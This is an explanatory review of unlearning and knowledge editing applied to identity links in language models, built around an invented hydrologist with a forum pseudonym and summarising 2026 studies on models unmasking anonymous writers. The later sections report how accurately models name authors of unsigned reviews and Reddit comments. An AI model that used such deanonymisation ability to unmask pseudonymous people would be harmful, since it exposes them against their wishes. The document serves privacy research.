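# Removing identity links from trained language models: pseudonyms, writing styles and real people

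## What a language model learns about people and how it can be changed

A large language model produces text by repeatedly predicting which word is likely to come next. Companies train these models on enormous amounts of writing, much of it about people, including news reports, staff pages, scientific articles and forum arguments. A trained model can therefore answer questions about many individuals without looking anything up. It may also connect things that their authors kept apart, such as a person's signed work and the posts they wrote under a pseudonym. Such a connection is called an identity link. Research on machine unlearning and knowledge editing studies how to remove or replace information in a trained model. Most experiments target everything a model has learned about a person, single facts or particular passages of text. Far fewer studies have tested whether the same techniques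 can remove an identity link.

Suppose a hydrologist named Ruth Tollvane works for the Harrowmere river authority (both are invented). She writes articles under her own name for a trade magazine about river gauges and flood forecasts. She also posts on a public forum as oxbow_ledger, mostly to complain about how river authorities issue flood warnings, and she would rather her colleagues did not know. She writes the same way in both places. She starts objections with "Granted," calls floods "loans falling due," and almost always gives a measurement with its margin of error. Both the articles and the posts mention a gauge that a flood tore out and that took eleven months to replace. No document states that Ruth Tollvane and oxbow_ledger are the same person. Suppose a developer then trains a language model on all of these articles and posts. This would not be unusual, since OpenAI's *How ChatGPT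 and our foundation models are developed* lists public forums and blogs among the company's sources.

### How text turns into weights

Training starts by splitting text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model turns each token into a list of numbers and passes the lists through a stack of layers. Each layer combines the numbers it receives with its own weights, adjustable numbers that are the same for every text. The numbers the layers compute for a particular text are called its activations. The last layer produces a probability for every token that could come next.

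The training program then compares this forecast with the token that did follow. The penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the actual token: about 0.7 for a probability of one half, 4.6 for one in a hundred. Over a whole text the penalties add up to

−Σ log p(wₜ | w₁ … wₜ₋₁),

where wₜ is the token at position t, and training consists of lowering this sum. An algorithm works out, for each weight, which direction of change would shrink the penalty, moves the weight slightly that way, and goes on to the next batch of text. OpenAI's *Training Data Summary Pursuant to California Civil Code Section 3111* puts the company's datasets at trillions of tokens.

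Suppose the training text includes the sentence "Ruth Tollvane works for the Harrowmere river authority." If the model gave "Harrowmere" a low probability, the update raises it by changing weights that the model also uses for many other sentences. The next article changes the same weights again, and the training procedure keeps no record of which document changed which weight. After training, the model has parametric knowledge, which is whatever it can produce from its weights alone, without a search engine or documents in the prompt.

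In *LMEnt*, Gottesman, Gilaie-Dotan and colleagues (2025) studied how models build up facts, and had to create the missing record of where the training text mentions each entity, meaning a particular person, place or thing. They trained models of up to a billion weights on English Wikipedia, 3.6 billion tokens split into 10.5 million chunks, and used software to mark where each chunk mentions an entity. The marks were not part of the models' training input. For example, the article on the American football player Josh Allen is split into two chunks, which the models process independently. The second refers to "Allen," and no label links him to the Allen in the first. The models still learned to answer questions about entities. The number of chunks that mention both the subject and the answer was the best predictor of a right answer, better than the number of people who view the subject's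 Wikipedia page. Among facts that came up often, those the models got right also had a somewhat larger share of chunks that named both the subject and the answer, rather than using words such as "he" or "the team."

By that measure, the model has a fair chance of learning that Tollvane works for Harrowmere, because the two names appear together in many bylines, but her name never appears in the same chunk as oxbow_ledger.

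Language models rely heavily on names to connect facts from separate documents. *Knowledgeless Language Models* (Cohen, Lechtenbörger and colleagues, 2026) describes matched pairs of models, one trained on ordinary text and the other on the same text with names replaced by placeholders such as PERSON184. Each placeholder stayed constant within a document but had no shared meaning across documents. On LAMA, a test of factual recall, a model with 1.7 billion weights trained on 20 billion tokens of ordinary text answered 33.8% of the questions from memory, while its placeholder-trained counterpart answered 3.7%. Part of this gap arose because the second model's questions also had the names masked, which made it impossible to answer, for example, which city PERSON184 comes from. The result is still consistent with the idea that models use names to link facts. A pseudonym is also a name, so a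 model could associate one set of facts with "Ruth Tollvane" and another with "oxbow_ledger" without any link between them.

### A string, a fact and an association

What a model holds about Tollvane can take several forms, and a method that removes one of them may leave the others in place.

The simplest thing a language model can learn about a person is a memorised string, an exact run of characters that it can complete once given the right opening. A phone number at the foot of one of Tollvane's articles could become one. Subramani, Ghate and Diab (2026), in *Personal Information Parroting in Language Models*, looked for such strings in Pythia, a family of models with public training data. They verified by hand 483 email addresses, phone numbers and IP addresses in that data. For each item, they gave each model up to 80 of the preceding tokens from the original document and let it continue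 with whatever it rated most probable. The largest model they tested, with 6.9 billion weights, reproduced 13.6% of the items exactly. The rate was 19.6% for email addresses and only 3 to 5% for phone numbers.

That result seems to conflict with OpenAI's statement on its help page that its models "do not store or retain copies" of their training data. The statement is right in the sense that a model contains no folder of documents, but its weights can still regenerate a passage character by character. The Pythia figures don't show how often this happens in OpenAI's own models. OpenAI filters its data and removes duplicates to make such regeneration rarer.

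Staufer (2025), in *What Should LLMs Forget?*, writes facts about people as triples (h, p, v) of a human, a property and a value, for instance (Ruth Tollvane, employer, Harrowmere river authority). To test whether a model has learned a triple, Staufer puts the true value and a set of false ones into the same sentence and computes the penalty used in training for each. Each score is then corrected for how probable the value is when the sentence names nobody ("This person's employer is …") and when it names people with similar names. The fact counts as learned if the true value ranks first. Without the correction, a large employer would score well for anyone, and the model would seem to know where they work. Across 15 models and 200 people, the learned associations increased with a person's presence on the web and with the size of the model.

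Whether a model learns a usable fact or only a string of words depends partly on how the training data presents the fact. *Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* (2026) compares Qwen3 models trained on one repeated sentence with models trained on a mixture of restatements, questions and implications of the same fact. The models trained on the repeated sentence scored 26 to 28 percentage points higher under lenient marking than under strict marking, because they often had something close to the answer but could not use it precisely. The gap was only 3 or 4 points for the models trained on the mixture. The number of exposures also matters. *Why Pretraining Fails to Share Cross-Lingual Knowledge* (2026) reports that in small models, with 360 million weights, accuracy on invented facts climbs steeply over the first 300 exposures and levels off around 1,000. Forty articles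 by Tollvane would put her low on that curve, but a model might still learn something about her, since Gottesman and colleagues found that their billion-weight model learned some facts that appeared ten times or fewer in its training data between two checkpoints.

A correct answer about a person does not prove that the model has stored the fact, because the model may have inferred it. *What Do LLMs Associate with Your Name?* (Staufer and Morehouse, 2026), a study with 303 residents of the European Union, found that GPT-4o gave 11 of 50 personal features with at least 60% accuracy, including gender, hair colour and languages. Many of these can be inferred from a first name and surname. Staufer and Morehouse caution that such probing can detect plausible inference as well as knowledge.

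An association between two bodies of information links what the model has learned under one name to what it has learned under another, or to a writing style. The model could then draw on what it learned from oxbow_ledger's posts to answer a question about Tollvane's views on flood warnings, even if it has not memorized a sentence saying that the two are the same person.

The closest experiment on whether training can produce a link that no document states concerns cities. In *Connecting the Dots*, Treutlein and colleagues (2024) took GPT-3.5, already a finished model, and trained it further on distances and compass directions between known cities and five places with meaningless labels. One example might state that "City 50337" lies 16,900 km from Sydney. Each place had about 5,000 such examples, all measured from cities at least 2,000 km away, and none revealed what the place was. The researchers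 then asked what City 50337 is, which country it is in and what people eat there, with no distances in the prompt. The models identified it as Paris and answered the other questions consistently better than a baseline that allowed for guessing. A model without the extra training essentially failed even with up to 200 of the examples in its prompt, which suggests that the inference took place during training rather than when the question was asked.

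Tollvane's case partly resembles this one. Her posts, like the distances, contain clues that fit one candidate, and the lost gauge is the best of them. But she is obscure and her clues are few and of mixed kinds, whereas Paris is among the most written-about places on earth and thousands of consistent measurements pointed to it. Treutlein and colleagues also found the ability unreliable, especially in smaller models trying to learn complex structures, although GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 are now several generations old and their failures are weak evidence about current systems. A follow-up, *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025), studies a related ability, in which a model uses facts stated earlier in its training to interpret examples of behaviour that come later.

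### Changing a model after training

Suppose Tollvane persuades the forum to delete everything oxbow_ledger ever posted. As Staufer explains, a search engine keeps an index that links words to documents, so it can stop returning the posts by removing their entries. A language model has no such entries, and its weights stay as they were when training ended, even after the posts are deleted. The deletion helps only with later models, and only if no copy of the posts survives elsewhere.

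The French data protection authority, CNIL, holds that people's rights extend to models that are not anonymous as well as to training datasets. But in *Ensuring and facilitating the exercise of data subjects' rights*, it acknowledges that exercising those rights on the model itself "presents particular and unprecedented difficulties." According to National Law Review's *Regulating the Irreversible* (2026), the European Data Protection Board acknowledges in its July 2026 draft guidelines on web scraping that making a model unlearn is not yet easy. In its Californian summary, OpenAI offers to remove certain personal information from ChatGPT's responses. Filtering the output could satisfy that wording without changing any of the model's weights.

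Machine unlearning means changing a trained model so that it behaves as though it had never seen specified material. *Causal Routing for Unlearning* (2026) divides the training data into a forget set, whose influence should be removed, and a retain set, which is everything else. Training a new model on the retain set alone achieves this by definition. Because retraining a large model takes so much compute, most methods instead adjust the existing weights, using a training objective with one term to remove the influence of the forget examples and another to preserve performance on retain examples. In practice, the retain examples are only a selection from the rest of the data. Peleg, Singh and colleagues (2026) argue in *Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly* that this selection sets the limits of what the model effectively forgets. If it contains nothing about other hydrologists, little in the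 procedure prevents the model from forgetting them along with Tollvane.

Developers who want a model to forget an entity usually collect texts about that entity into a "forget set", as *A Survey on Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2025) describes. Xu, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models*, point out that a fact may derive from records nobody can identify, so a convenient forget set can miss some of its sources. Tollvane's request is even harder to meet this way because no text states the connection she wants removed. The developer could put all of oxbow_ledger's posts into the forget set, but that would target the posts themselves, including any sound hydrology in them, when Tollvane objects only to having her name attached.

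Knowledge editing is a targeted change to a model's weights meant to replace one fact with another. *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026) gives the usual form of a fact as a triple of head entity, relation and tail entity, such as ("Rome," "is located in," "Italy"). The edit keeps the head and relation but replaces the tail, which *Revisiting Parameter-Based Knowledge Editing in Large Language Models* (2026) writes as a step from (h, r, t) to (h, r, t*). A good edit still works when the question is reworded, and it leaves unrelated facts alone. If Tollvane changed jobs, the edit would be easy to specify because her new employer would replace Harrowmere. It is hard to choose a new tail for the triple (oxbow_ledger, is the pseudonym of, Ruth Tollvane), and any other real name would attribute her complaints to someone else.

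## What an identity link is and what counts as removing one

A set of triples (s, r, o), for subject, relation and object, forms a graph. Each entity is a node, and each triple is an edge labelled r from s to o. For example, an edge labelled "employer" might run from Ruth Tollvane to the Harrowmere river authority, and one labelled "complains about" might run from oxbow_ledger to flood warnings. A model that has learned from both the articles and the posts but has not connected them has a separate node for each name.

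An ordinary fact adds one edge to this graph, while an identity link merges two nodes. If u ~ v means that u and v are the same person, then whatever holds of one holds of the other:

if u ~ v and (u, r, o), then (v, r, o).

The same goes for triples in which the person is the object.

Suppose the model has 40 facts under oxbow_ledger and 25 under Ruth Tollvane. Merging the nodes gives one person 65 facts and creates 40 × 25 = 1,000 pairs that combine a fact from the posts with a fact from the articles. Adding one ordinary fact about Tollvane before the merge would create only 25 pairs. Most of the 1,000 pairs would interest nobody, but one that combines her employer's name with her complaint about its flood warnings could prevent her from being promoted. If the model also links oxbow_ledger to an account on another site with ten facts, those facts become linked to Tollvane too, which adds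 650 pairs.

The graph describes what a model can produce, and real links are less clear-cut than a complete merger. A model might give Tollvane a 10% probability of being oxbow_ledger, or carry over only some facts. It might also attach the pseudonym to the wrong hydrologist, which would still be an identity link, and perhaps a more harmful one. One way to measure a link's strength is to adapt the correction that Staufer uses for single facts, and calculate how much more probability the model assigns to facts from the posts when they are stated about Tollvane than when they are stated about other hydrologists with similar careers.

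### Kinds of link and their directions

The simplest identity link connects an alias to a name, as when a model answers "Ruth Tollvane" when asked who oxbow_ledger is. A description can also identify someone without an alias, because details that many people share may together fit only one person. *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026), a draft by the European Data Protection Board, gives the example of a street where many people wear black suits and many walk dogs, but only one does both. Similarly, "the hydrologist who waited eleven months for a new gauge" might be enough to identify Tollvane.

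A link from a writing style to a person depends on patterns across a whole body of text, such as Tollvane's use of "Granted," and margins of error. It fits the knowledge graph less neatly because no single triple represents it.

A model can also link two records that contain no name, such as two unsigned posts by the same writer. This can matter even if the link never leads to a legal name. The EDPB describes an advertising company that recognises people by their device settings and follows them across websites under a pseudonym. The EDPB considers those people identifiable because the company can tell them apart and treat them differently. The name oxbow_ledger has a similar effect because it connects 40 scattered facts. A legal commentary, *The EDPB 01/2025 Guidelines on Pseudonymisation*, notes that pseudonymisation can help with linking as well as confidentiality.

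A document may state any of these links directly. If a moderator wrote "oxbow_ledger is Ruth Tollvane from Harrowmere," the developer can search for that sentence and put it in the forget set. Other links exist only because the model inferred them across documents, as GPT-3.5 did when it worked out from distances that City 50337 was Paris. In an intermediate case, one page might mention that oxbow_ledger gave the closing talk at a conference, and the conference programme might list Tollvane as the closing speaker. Neither page alone identifies her as oxbow_ledger, so a developer searching for a statement of the link would find none.

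Each link also has two directions. A forum user with a grudge starts from the pseudonym oxbow_ledger and wants the name Tollvane, while a curious colleague starts from the name and wants the posts. A model may make the link in one direction but not the other, even though the two are logically equivalent.

Sun, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What Does It Mean to Forget a Person?*, measured such a gap in models that process images as well as text. They trained the models on profiles of 60 synthetic people, each with photographs, fingerprints and documents, and then used existing unlearning methods to remove five of them. One method changes only weights associated with language. After it was applied to three sizes of Qwen3-VL, the models could give a person's attribute in only 17%, 40% and 4% of the cases they had answered correctly in both directions before unlearning. When asked whose attribute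 it was, they named the right person in 67%, 100% and 60% of those cases. With other models, the imbalance was sometimes reversed. The experiment concerns links between people and their attributes rather than between two names, but it is good evidence that testing in one direction can miss links that survive in the other.

### Node and edge requirements

Yamashita, Yamanaka and colleagues (2025), in *Concept Unlearning in Large Language Models via Self-Constructed Knowledge Triplets*, use a graph to define what it means to remove a person or event from a model. Their forgetting target is an entity together with U, the set of all triples that have the entity as subject or object. Let g(x) be the set of triples that a reader could extract from a text x (they suggest GPT-4o as the reader). The requirement is then that, for every prompt x and every triple t in U,

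if t is not in g(x), then t is not in g(x followed by the model's answer).

In other words, the answer must not complete any triple about the target that the prompt did not already contain. Their example is a model that should forget Harry Potter. If it answers "Who defeated Voldemort?" with "Harry Potter", the prompt and answer together yield the triple (Harry Potter, defeated, Voldemort), and the model fails. Exempting the prompt makes sense because if a user pastes in an article that unmasks oxbow_ledger, a summary that repeats the name reveals nothing about the weights.

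Nobody can check every possible prompt, so Yamashita and colleagues test two narrower requirements. Node unlearning means the model does not output the target when the prompt gives a relation and an attribute, as in the Voldemort question. To measure it, they blank out the target's name in a text about the target and ask the model to fill the gap. Edge unlearning means the model does not output the attribute when the prompt gives the target and the relation, so "Harry Potter studied at …" should not produce "Hogwarts." To measure this, they turn triples into sentences and blank out the attribute.

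The definition helps in a case like Tollvane's because it concerns what the model can output, so the developer does not need to find the documents responsible. But it is meant for deleting a whole entity, which it identifies by name. If the developer applied it to "Ruth Tollvane," the model would have to lose all 25 facts under her name, including her public job, and could keep the 40 under oxbow_ledger. If the developer applied it to both names, the model would have to lose all 65 facts.

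It can be adapted to a link by choosing a different U. Let u be oxbow_ledger and v be Ruth Tollvane. The triples to remove are the link itself and every triple that exists only because of the merger:

The set U contains the statement that u is the same person as v, the facts (v, r, o) carried over from u, and the facts (u, r, o) carried over from v, where r is a relation and o is its object.

In the example, the forget set contains one triple for the link and up to 65 for the facts it carries across, while the 65 original triples belong in the retain set. For the link triple, with Tollvane as the target, node unlearning stops the model from giving the name when asked about the pseudonym, and edge unlearning stops it from giving the pseudonym when asked about the name. The carried-over triples also need tests, because a model that no longer connects the two names on request has still kept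 most of what made the link useful if it gives oxbow_ledger's opinions when someone asks what Tollvane thinks of flood warnings.

This definition does not resolve the problem of facts that appear in both sources. If a user asks who wrote about the lost gauge, a model that recalls everything in the retain set would correctly name both Tollvane and oxbow_ledger, and the user could infer that they are the same person.

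### Identity links in data protection law

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) does not mention links inside a model. Article 4 defines personal data as information relating to an identified or identifiable person, and Article 17 lets people demand the erasure of such data under certain conditions. Article 4 also defines pseudonymisation as processing personal data so that nobody can attribute them to a person without extra information, which is stored separately. According to *Anonymisation / pseudonymisation*, by the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), this makes data harder to link to someone "without aiming at completely cutting that link," whereas anonymisation does cut it. The board's draft guidelines make linkage one of three tests of anonymity, along with the isolation of records and inference. According to the law firm William Fry, data pass the linkage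 test if nobody can link a record "with certainty or high likelihood" to the same individual's record in another dataset. In *Judgment of the Court in Case C-413/23 P* (2025), the EU's Court of Justice held that pseudonymised data are not always personal data for everyone, since some recipients may be unable to identify the person. It also held that opinions are necessarily closely linked to whoever expresses them, which is relevant to a forum full of complaints. The guidelines and the definition of personal data may still change. The board's draft was open for comment until 30 October 2026, as Inside Privacy (2026) notes. The European Commission has proposed narrowing the definition, but according to White, in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*, the member states agreed in October 2026 to keep the existing one, and the European Parliament had yet to settle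 its position.

### Four criteria of removal

The easiest criterion to meet is that the model does not state the link in reply to a direct query, such as "Who is oxbow_ledger?" An output filter can achieve that.

Lower recall of a person's attributes is weak evidence that the association has gone. Sun and colleagues also tested "identity binding" by showing a model two records of the same person and asking whether they belong together. In the smallest Qwen3-VL model, three variants of one unlearning method cut attribute recall from 99% to between 32% and 42%, but the rate at which the model confirmed a match rose from 43% to between 70% and 93%. Every pair in the test was a true match, so a model that had only become more likely to answer yes would get the same result. That probably explains part of the rise, since the rate also rose for the people the model was supposed to retain, from 34%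 to between 54% and 74%. It explains the results for the largest Qwen3-VL model less well, because the language-only variant raised the rate from 65% to 78% for the people the model was supposed to forget and lowered it from 52% to 30% for everyone else.

A stricter criterion is that the model also fails indirect queries, which reach the link by alias, description, style or reasoning. A tester might ask which trade journalist would agree with oxbow_ledger about gauges, or paste in a post and ask who could have written it. The EDPB's (2024) opinion on when an AI model counts as anonymous is comparably broad. It requires that the likelihood of extracting personal data directly from the model and that of obtaining them through queries, "intentionally or not," both be insignificant. A tester can only ask a limited number of questions, so a pass shows only that those particular questions didn't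 work.

The retraining standard avoids the need to think of every question, at least in principle. If A is the training procedure, D the training data and F the forget set, the unlearned model should behave like A(D∖F), a model trained on everything in D except F. The EDPB proposes a similar comparison for a different purpose, to decide whether an inference about someone draws on that person's data. It compares two versions of the processed data, one with the records of an imaginary John Smith and one without. If the inference about him works equally well from both, it comes from knowledge of the population at large.

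F is easy to define for a link that a document states, because it consists of the documents that state it. For an inferred link, F could be all of oxbow_ledger's posts, only the passages about the gauge, or the bylines on the articles. If F is all the posts, the retrained model also lacks the 40 facts. Each choice produces a different retrained model, and an unlearning method could match one but not another. The standard is therefore undefined for an inferred link until somebody decides what the model should never have read.

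The most demanding criterion is that nobody can derive the link from what is left. Taken literally, this would be almost impossible to meet, so it needs a limit on who is trying and what they can use. The EDPB's guidelines set such a limit for data in general. It covers the means that someone is reasonably likely to use, given the cost, the time, the available technology and any additional information within reach, and the likelihood of identification must be insignificant rather than zero. The board expects AI agents to make such attempts cheaper, so a link that is safe by this measure today may not stay safe. The result also depends on whether "what is left" includes sources outside the model. The facts in the weights might not be enough by themselves, but might be enough when combined with the forum posts, if those are still online and the model can search the web.

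These criteria have no simple order of strictness. If nobody can derive the link, the model will also fail indirect queries and will not state the link, except by a lucky guess. But a model can match its retrained counterpart exactly and still name Tollvane, if the counterpart would too. A model can also meet any criterion except the retraining standard by losing far more than the link. Sun and colleagues observed this with a method designed for reasoning models. In the middle-sized Qwen3-VL, the method cut recall about the people to be forgotten to 12%, close to the 10% the model scored before it was trained on any profiles, but it also cut recall about everyone else from 100% to 9%, so a claim of removal needs evidence about the retain set.

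### Four hard cases

The criteria agree on easy cases and come apart on harder ones.

| Case | Does not state the link | Fails indirect queries | Matches a retrained model | Nobody can derive the link |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Famous pen name | Possible with training or a filter | Unlikely, since the two names share so many facts | Possible, but the retrained model may state the link | Only if the model loses most of what it has on one name |
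| Secret pseudonym | Often true before any unlearning | Depends on clues such as the gauge | Depends on the choice of forget set | No, while enough clues remain on both sides |
| Model that refuses | Yes | Only where the refusal applies | No | No |
| Model never told, but able to infer | Yes, until someone asks the right question | No | Yes, with no change at all | No |

Mary Ann Evans published *Middlemarch* as George Eliot, and many texts say so. If a developer deleted every sentence that states this link and trained a new model on the rest, the remaining texts would still give both names the same novels, the same partner and the same year of death. The new model could well infer that they were the same person. If it did, an unlearned model that matched it would meet the retraining standard and still name Evans when asked who Eliot was. Hardly anyone would want this link removed, since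 the model would then be wrong about English literature, but the example shows that deleting explicit statements may achieve little when two names share many other facts.

When a pseudonym is secret, it is hard to know whether the model ever linked it to a real person. A model may be unable to name Tollvane even before the developer tries to remove the link, so its failure to name her afterwards proves nothing unless the developer also asked the original model the same questions. The developer has to know the answer to ask those questions. To request removal, Tollvane would therefore have to state in writing that she is oxbow_ledger. Her request might be the first written record of the link, and she would have to trust the company to keep it out of the next training run.

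A refusal may reveal the link it is meant to hide. Suppose a model replies "I can't discuss that" when a user asks whether oxbow_ledger is Ruth Tollvane, but "I have no evidence of that" for every other hydrologist the user tries. The user has learned the answer from the refusal. A policy of refusing to unmask any pseudonym would prevent this, but it would also stop the model from telling a student who George Eliot was. Either policy may leave the weights unchanged, so a prompt that gets around the refusal could still bring out the link. A model retrained without the link would have none to reveal, and would give the same answer for Tollvane as for anyone else.

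The retraining standard and the derivation criterion conflict when a model was never told the link but can infer it. Suppose the model has learned the articles and the posts as two separate nodes, and connects them only when a user asks who oxbow_ledger might be and it compares the candidates. Strictly speaking, it has no identity link, because an identity link is a learned association and the model makes this connection while answering. There is no document to delete, and retraining on the same data would give the same model, so the retraining standard is already met. Tollvane would be no better off, though, since the user still gets her name. To prevent that, the developer would have to remove some of the facts from one node or weaken the model's general ability to compare pieces of writing.

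## How well current models connect a text to its writer

In 2026 the journalist Kelsey Piper gave Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 a 125-word passage from one of her unpublished essays and asked who wrote it. The model put her name first, according to the blog post *Claude Opus can now identify an author from their writing*. One success with a professional writer is little evidence of how often this works, or for whom.

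Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author*, used 18,677 texts to test how well models identify a text's writer. They gave each model one text at a time and asked it to name the writer, cite its evidence and state its confidence. The model had no web search or other tools, no list of candidates and no samples of anyone's writing, so a correct answer had to come from the text and what the model had learned in training.

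The researchers chose texts whose authorship the models were unlikely to have memorised. Most are peer reviews (15,136, by 3,342 people) written for the 2020 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML). The conference never published these reviews or revealed who wrote which. Hal Daumé III, one of the researchers, had been the conference's program co-chair and ran this part alone so that his colleagues never saw the reviews. Another 1,258 texts are comments of at least 200 words from 32 communities on the discussion site Reddit. The rest are mainly journal reviews, papers on language technology and stories. All the public texts appeared after 22 September 2026, when Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5. Claude Fable 5.2 came out in November, but its stated knowledge cutoff is June.

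The table gives the percentage of texts for which each model named the right writer, leaving out refusals. For papers, any co-author counts.

| Model | ICML reviews | Reddit comments | Journal reviews | Papers | Stories |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 55.5 | 31.1 | 21.4 | 46.2 | 32.0 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 48.8 | 16.8 | 15.2 | 34.7 | 19.9 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 37.7 | 10.0 | 16.9 | 31.7 | 18.7 |
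| GPT-6.1 Sol | 22.3 | 5.2 | 13.0 | 22.5 | 22.8 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 5.4 | 5.3 | 5.7 | 7.6 | 2.4 |

The ICML figures count a name as a match even if the first name is abbreviated or the middle name is missing. With exact matching, Fable 5.2 scores 50.2%. It also named the writer of 56% of 398 reviews that six researchers contributed from their own files. The journal reviews look harder to attribute than they are, because a detector labelled about half of them as AI-written. Fable 5.2 named the reviewer for 39% of the reviews it did not label as AI-written.

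Fable 5.2's stated confidence makes its answers more useful to someone trying to unmask a writer. On the public texts, it gave a confidence of 25% or more for a quarter of its answers, and 87% of those were right. DeepSeek's stated confidence was much less useful, averaging 43% when only 5% of its answers were correct.

The answers also vary between runs. Desai and colleagues gave Fable 5.2 each of the Reddit comments five times, and it was right every time for 25% of them and wrong every time for 63%. For the remaining 12%, a single query could have given either result, so anyone who tests a model before and after unlearning should repeat each query.

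### Usernames and legal names

The correct answer is a person's name for an ICML review but a username for a Reddit comment, which links the comment only to a pseudonym. If a model is given a copy of a complaint about flood warnings and answers "oxbow_ledger," the user learns only the username already shown above the post on the forum. To identify Ruth Tollvane, the person behind that username, the model must also connect the post or the pseudonym to her. Desai and colleagues did not test that step, so the 31% figure does not measure how often Fable 5.2 discovers who Reddit users are.

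A model can still expose someone by naming a username. If Tollvane posted a complaint from a second account to keep it separate from the first, oxbow_ledger, a model that recognised oxbow_ledger as the writer would link the two accounts.

The ICML experiment comes closer to the link Ruth Tollvane worries about. The reviews were unsigned, but many of the reviewers had published papers under their own names, and the models could learn from those. A model might similarly name Tollvane as the writer of a post by oxbow_ledger because of her magazine articles. Her case is probably harder, because a review of a machine learning paper narrows the candidates to a few thousand specialists, many of whom have written a lot online, while a complaint about flood warnings could come from anyone who lives near a river.

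Since the ICML reviews were never public, the models can't have stored who wrote each one. They must have learned something more general about the reviewers, such as their subjects, opinions and habits of phrasing, and associated it with their names. This identity link between a person and their writing also works on texts the person hasn't written yet.

### What makes a writer recognisable

Accuracy rises steeply with the amount a person has written. Desai and colleagues counted each Reddit account's posts and comments in the same community over a year. Fable 5.2 named the account behind 2% of comments when that count was zero, 13% when it was 1 to 50, 33% when it was 51 to 200, 54% when it was 201 to 500 and 69% when it was above 500. If oxbow_ledger posted 40 times a year, she would fall in the 13% group. The pattern is similar for fiction writers. Fable 5.2 identified 4% of stories by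 authors without a profile on the book site Goodreads, and all 34 stories by authors whose books have at least 10,000 ratings there.

Part of the Reddit pattern could come from guessing a community's busiest member, which will sometimes be right. Such guessing can't explain most of the pattern, because naming the busiest account in each of the 32 communities would identify at most 32 of the 860 accounts, and Fable 5.2 correctly named about 225 at least once.

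The developers don't publish their training data, so outsiders can't count how much of a person's writing a model has seen. For the ICML reviewers, Desai and colleagues instead counted how often each reviewer's name appears near the name of a machine learning conference in Dolma, an open collection of training text. This count had a correlation of 0.31 with Fable 5.2's success on that reviewer, compared with 0.13 for the number of papers the reviewer had published and 0.11 for citations.

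Asking the model how familiar a writer was predicted better whether it would identify them. The researchers gave it a name or username with no text, asked it to rate how familiar the name was from 0 to 3, and averaged two answers. Fable 5.2 identified the writers of none of the ICML reviews by people it rated 0 and 76% of those by people it rated 3. On Reddit, Opus 5.5 named the writer of 44% of comments from accounts it rated 1.5 or higher and 4% of the others. In a random pair of one account that Opus 5.5 identified and one that it did not, the identified account has the higher rating about 89% of the time. Ranking the pair by posting activity gives the right order 78% of the time.

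One model's ratings of how familiar people are also predict how accurately another model identifies their writing. Opus 5.5 correctly named the writer for 35% of the journal reviews by people whom Gemini 4 Argon rated as familiar, and for under 5% of the rest. This suggests that the two models have learned about many of the same people, presumably because their training data overlap.

Someone like Tollvane could ask a model the familiarity question about "Ruth Tollvane" in one conversation and "oxbow_ledger" in another, without revealing that both names are hers. Two low ratings would be fairly reassuring. Two high ratings would mean that the model has learned about both names, but not necessarily that it has connected them.

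More reasoning can help a model identify writers it knows only slightly. Desai and colleagues tested models on 442 comments from 216 accounts at different levels of reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much intermediate text a model writes before it answers. For accounts that Fable 5.2 rated very familiar, accuracy was 88% at the lowest effort and 89% at the highest. For accounts it rated a little familiar, accuracy rose from 8% to 38%, with most of the gain at the highest setting. The size of this gain is uncertain because only 19 accounts were in the less familiar group, but Opus 5.5 showed the same pattern.

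Fable 5.2's accuracy on a sample of 2,000 reviews also rose from 55% to 76% when the researchers gave it the 3,672 names on ICML's public list of reviewers. It could not have exceeded 84%, since some reviewers had opted out of the list. For about a fifth of the reviews, then, the weights held enough information for the model to pick the writer from the list but not to name the writer without it. An unlearning method could pass a test in which the model is asked "Who wrote this?" at low effort and still leave much of that weaker knowledge in place.

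### Subject matter and style

Journal reviewers are easier to identify when they cite their own papers. Fable 5.2 named 80% of the reviewers who did so, compared with 17% of those who did not. But only 106 of the 1,559 reviews contain such a citation, so most of the model's correct answers came from other clues.

A model might name an expert only because it knows who works on a subject. To test this, Desai and colleagues took 34 recent papers that their detector had classed as human-written. They gave Opus 5.5 five keywords for each paper and asked it to name one early-career and one senior researcher who work on the problem. For 12% of the papers, at least one of the two was an author. With the title and abstract, the figure was 53%. When the model received the whole main text and had to say who wrote it, the figure was 76%.

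The rise from 53% to 76% does not isolate the effect of style, because the full text also contains citations, methods and examples that its abstract lacks, and the question changed from who works on this to who wrote it. The difference is eight papers out of 34. The journal reviews give a clearer result, because a paper's subject is little help in identifying its reviewer. Opus 5.5 correctly guessed the reviewer only 2% of the time from the paper's title and abstract, but 28% of the time when it could read the review.

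The models' explanations suggest that a text's content helps identify its writer more than its layout does. Fable 5.2 was right more often when it cited a reviewer's technical reasoning or references to earlier work, and less often when it cited the layout of the review. This is weaker evidence than the comparisons above, because a model's explanation may not match what determined its answer.

In *Large Language Models Threaten Double-blind Review*, Gloire and Mitra (2026) gave models a paper's title, its abstract and the names of five possible authors. When all five worked on related problems, Qwen2.5-72B, a model from 2024, ranked the right person first for 42% of papers. Random guessing would score 20%. Twenty researchers scored 11% on the same task, and Gloire and Mitra present this as the human baseline. Because it is below chance, the comparison makes the model look better than it should.

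Gloire and Mitra's comparison of different sets of candidates is more informative. For each paper, they took the smallest group of names that together held at least half of the model's confidence. This group included the author 84% of the time when the wrong candidates came from unrelated fields, but only 62% or 51% of the time when they worked on similar problems, depending on which database supplied them. Much of the model's success therefore came from matching people to fields. Gloire and Mitra attribute the remaining success to how researchers frame problems rather than to their writing style, but an abstract can reflect both, and their experiment cannot separate the two.

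### Matching profiles by search

A system can also connect two bodies of text without having learned anything about their writer. Lermen, Paleka and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, studied 338 users of Hacker News, a technology forum, who had linked their accounts to their LinkedIn profiles. The researchers removed names and other direct identifiers from a summary of each user's posts and gave the summary to a model that could search the web. The model correctly identified 226 users (67%), and about 90% of the names it offered were right.

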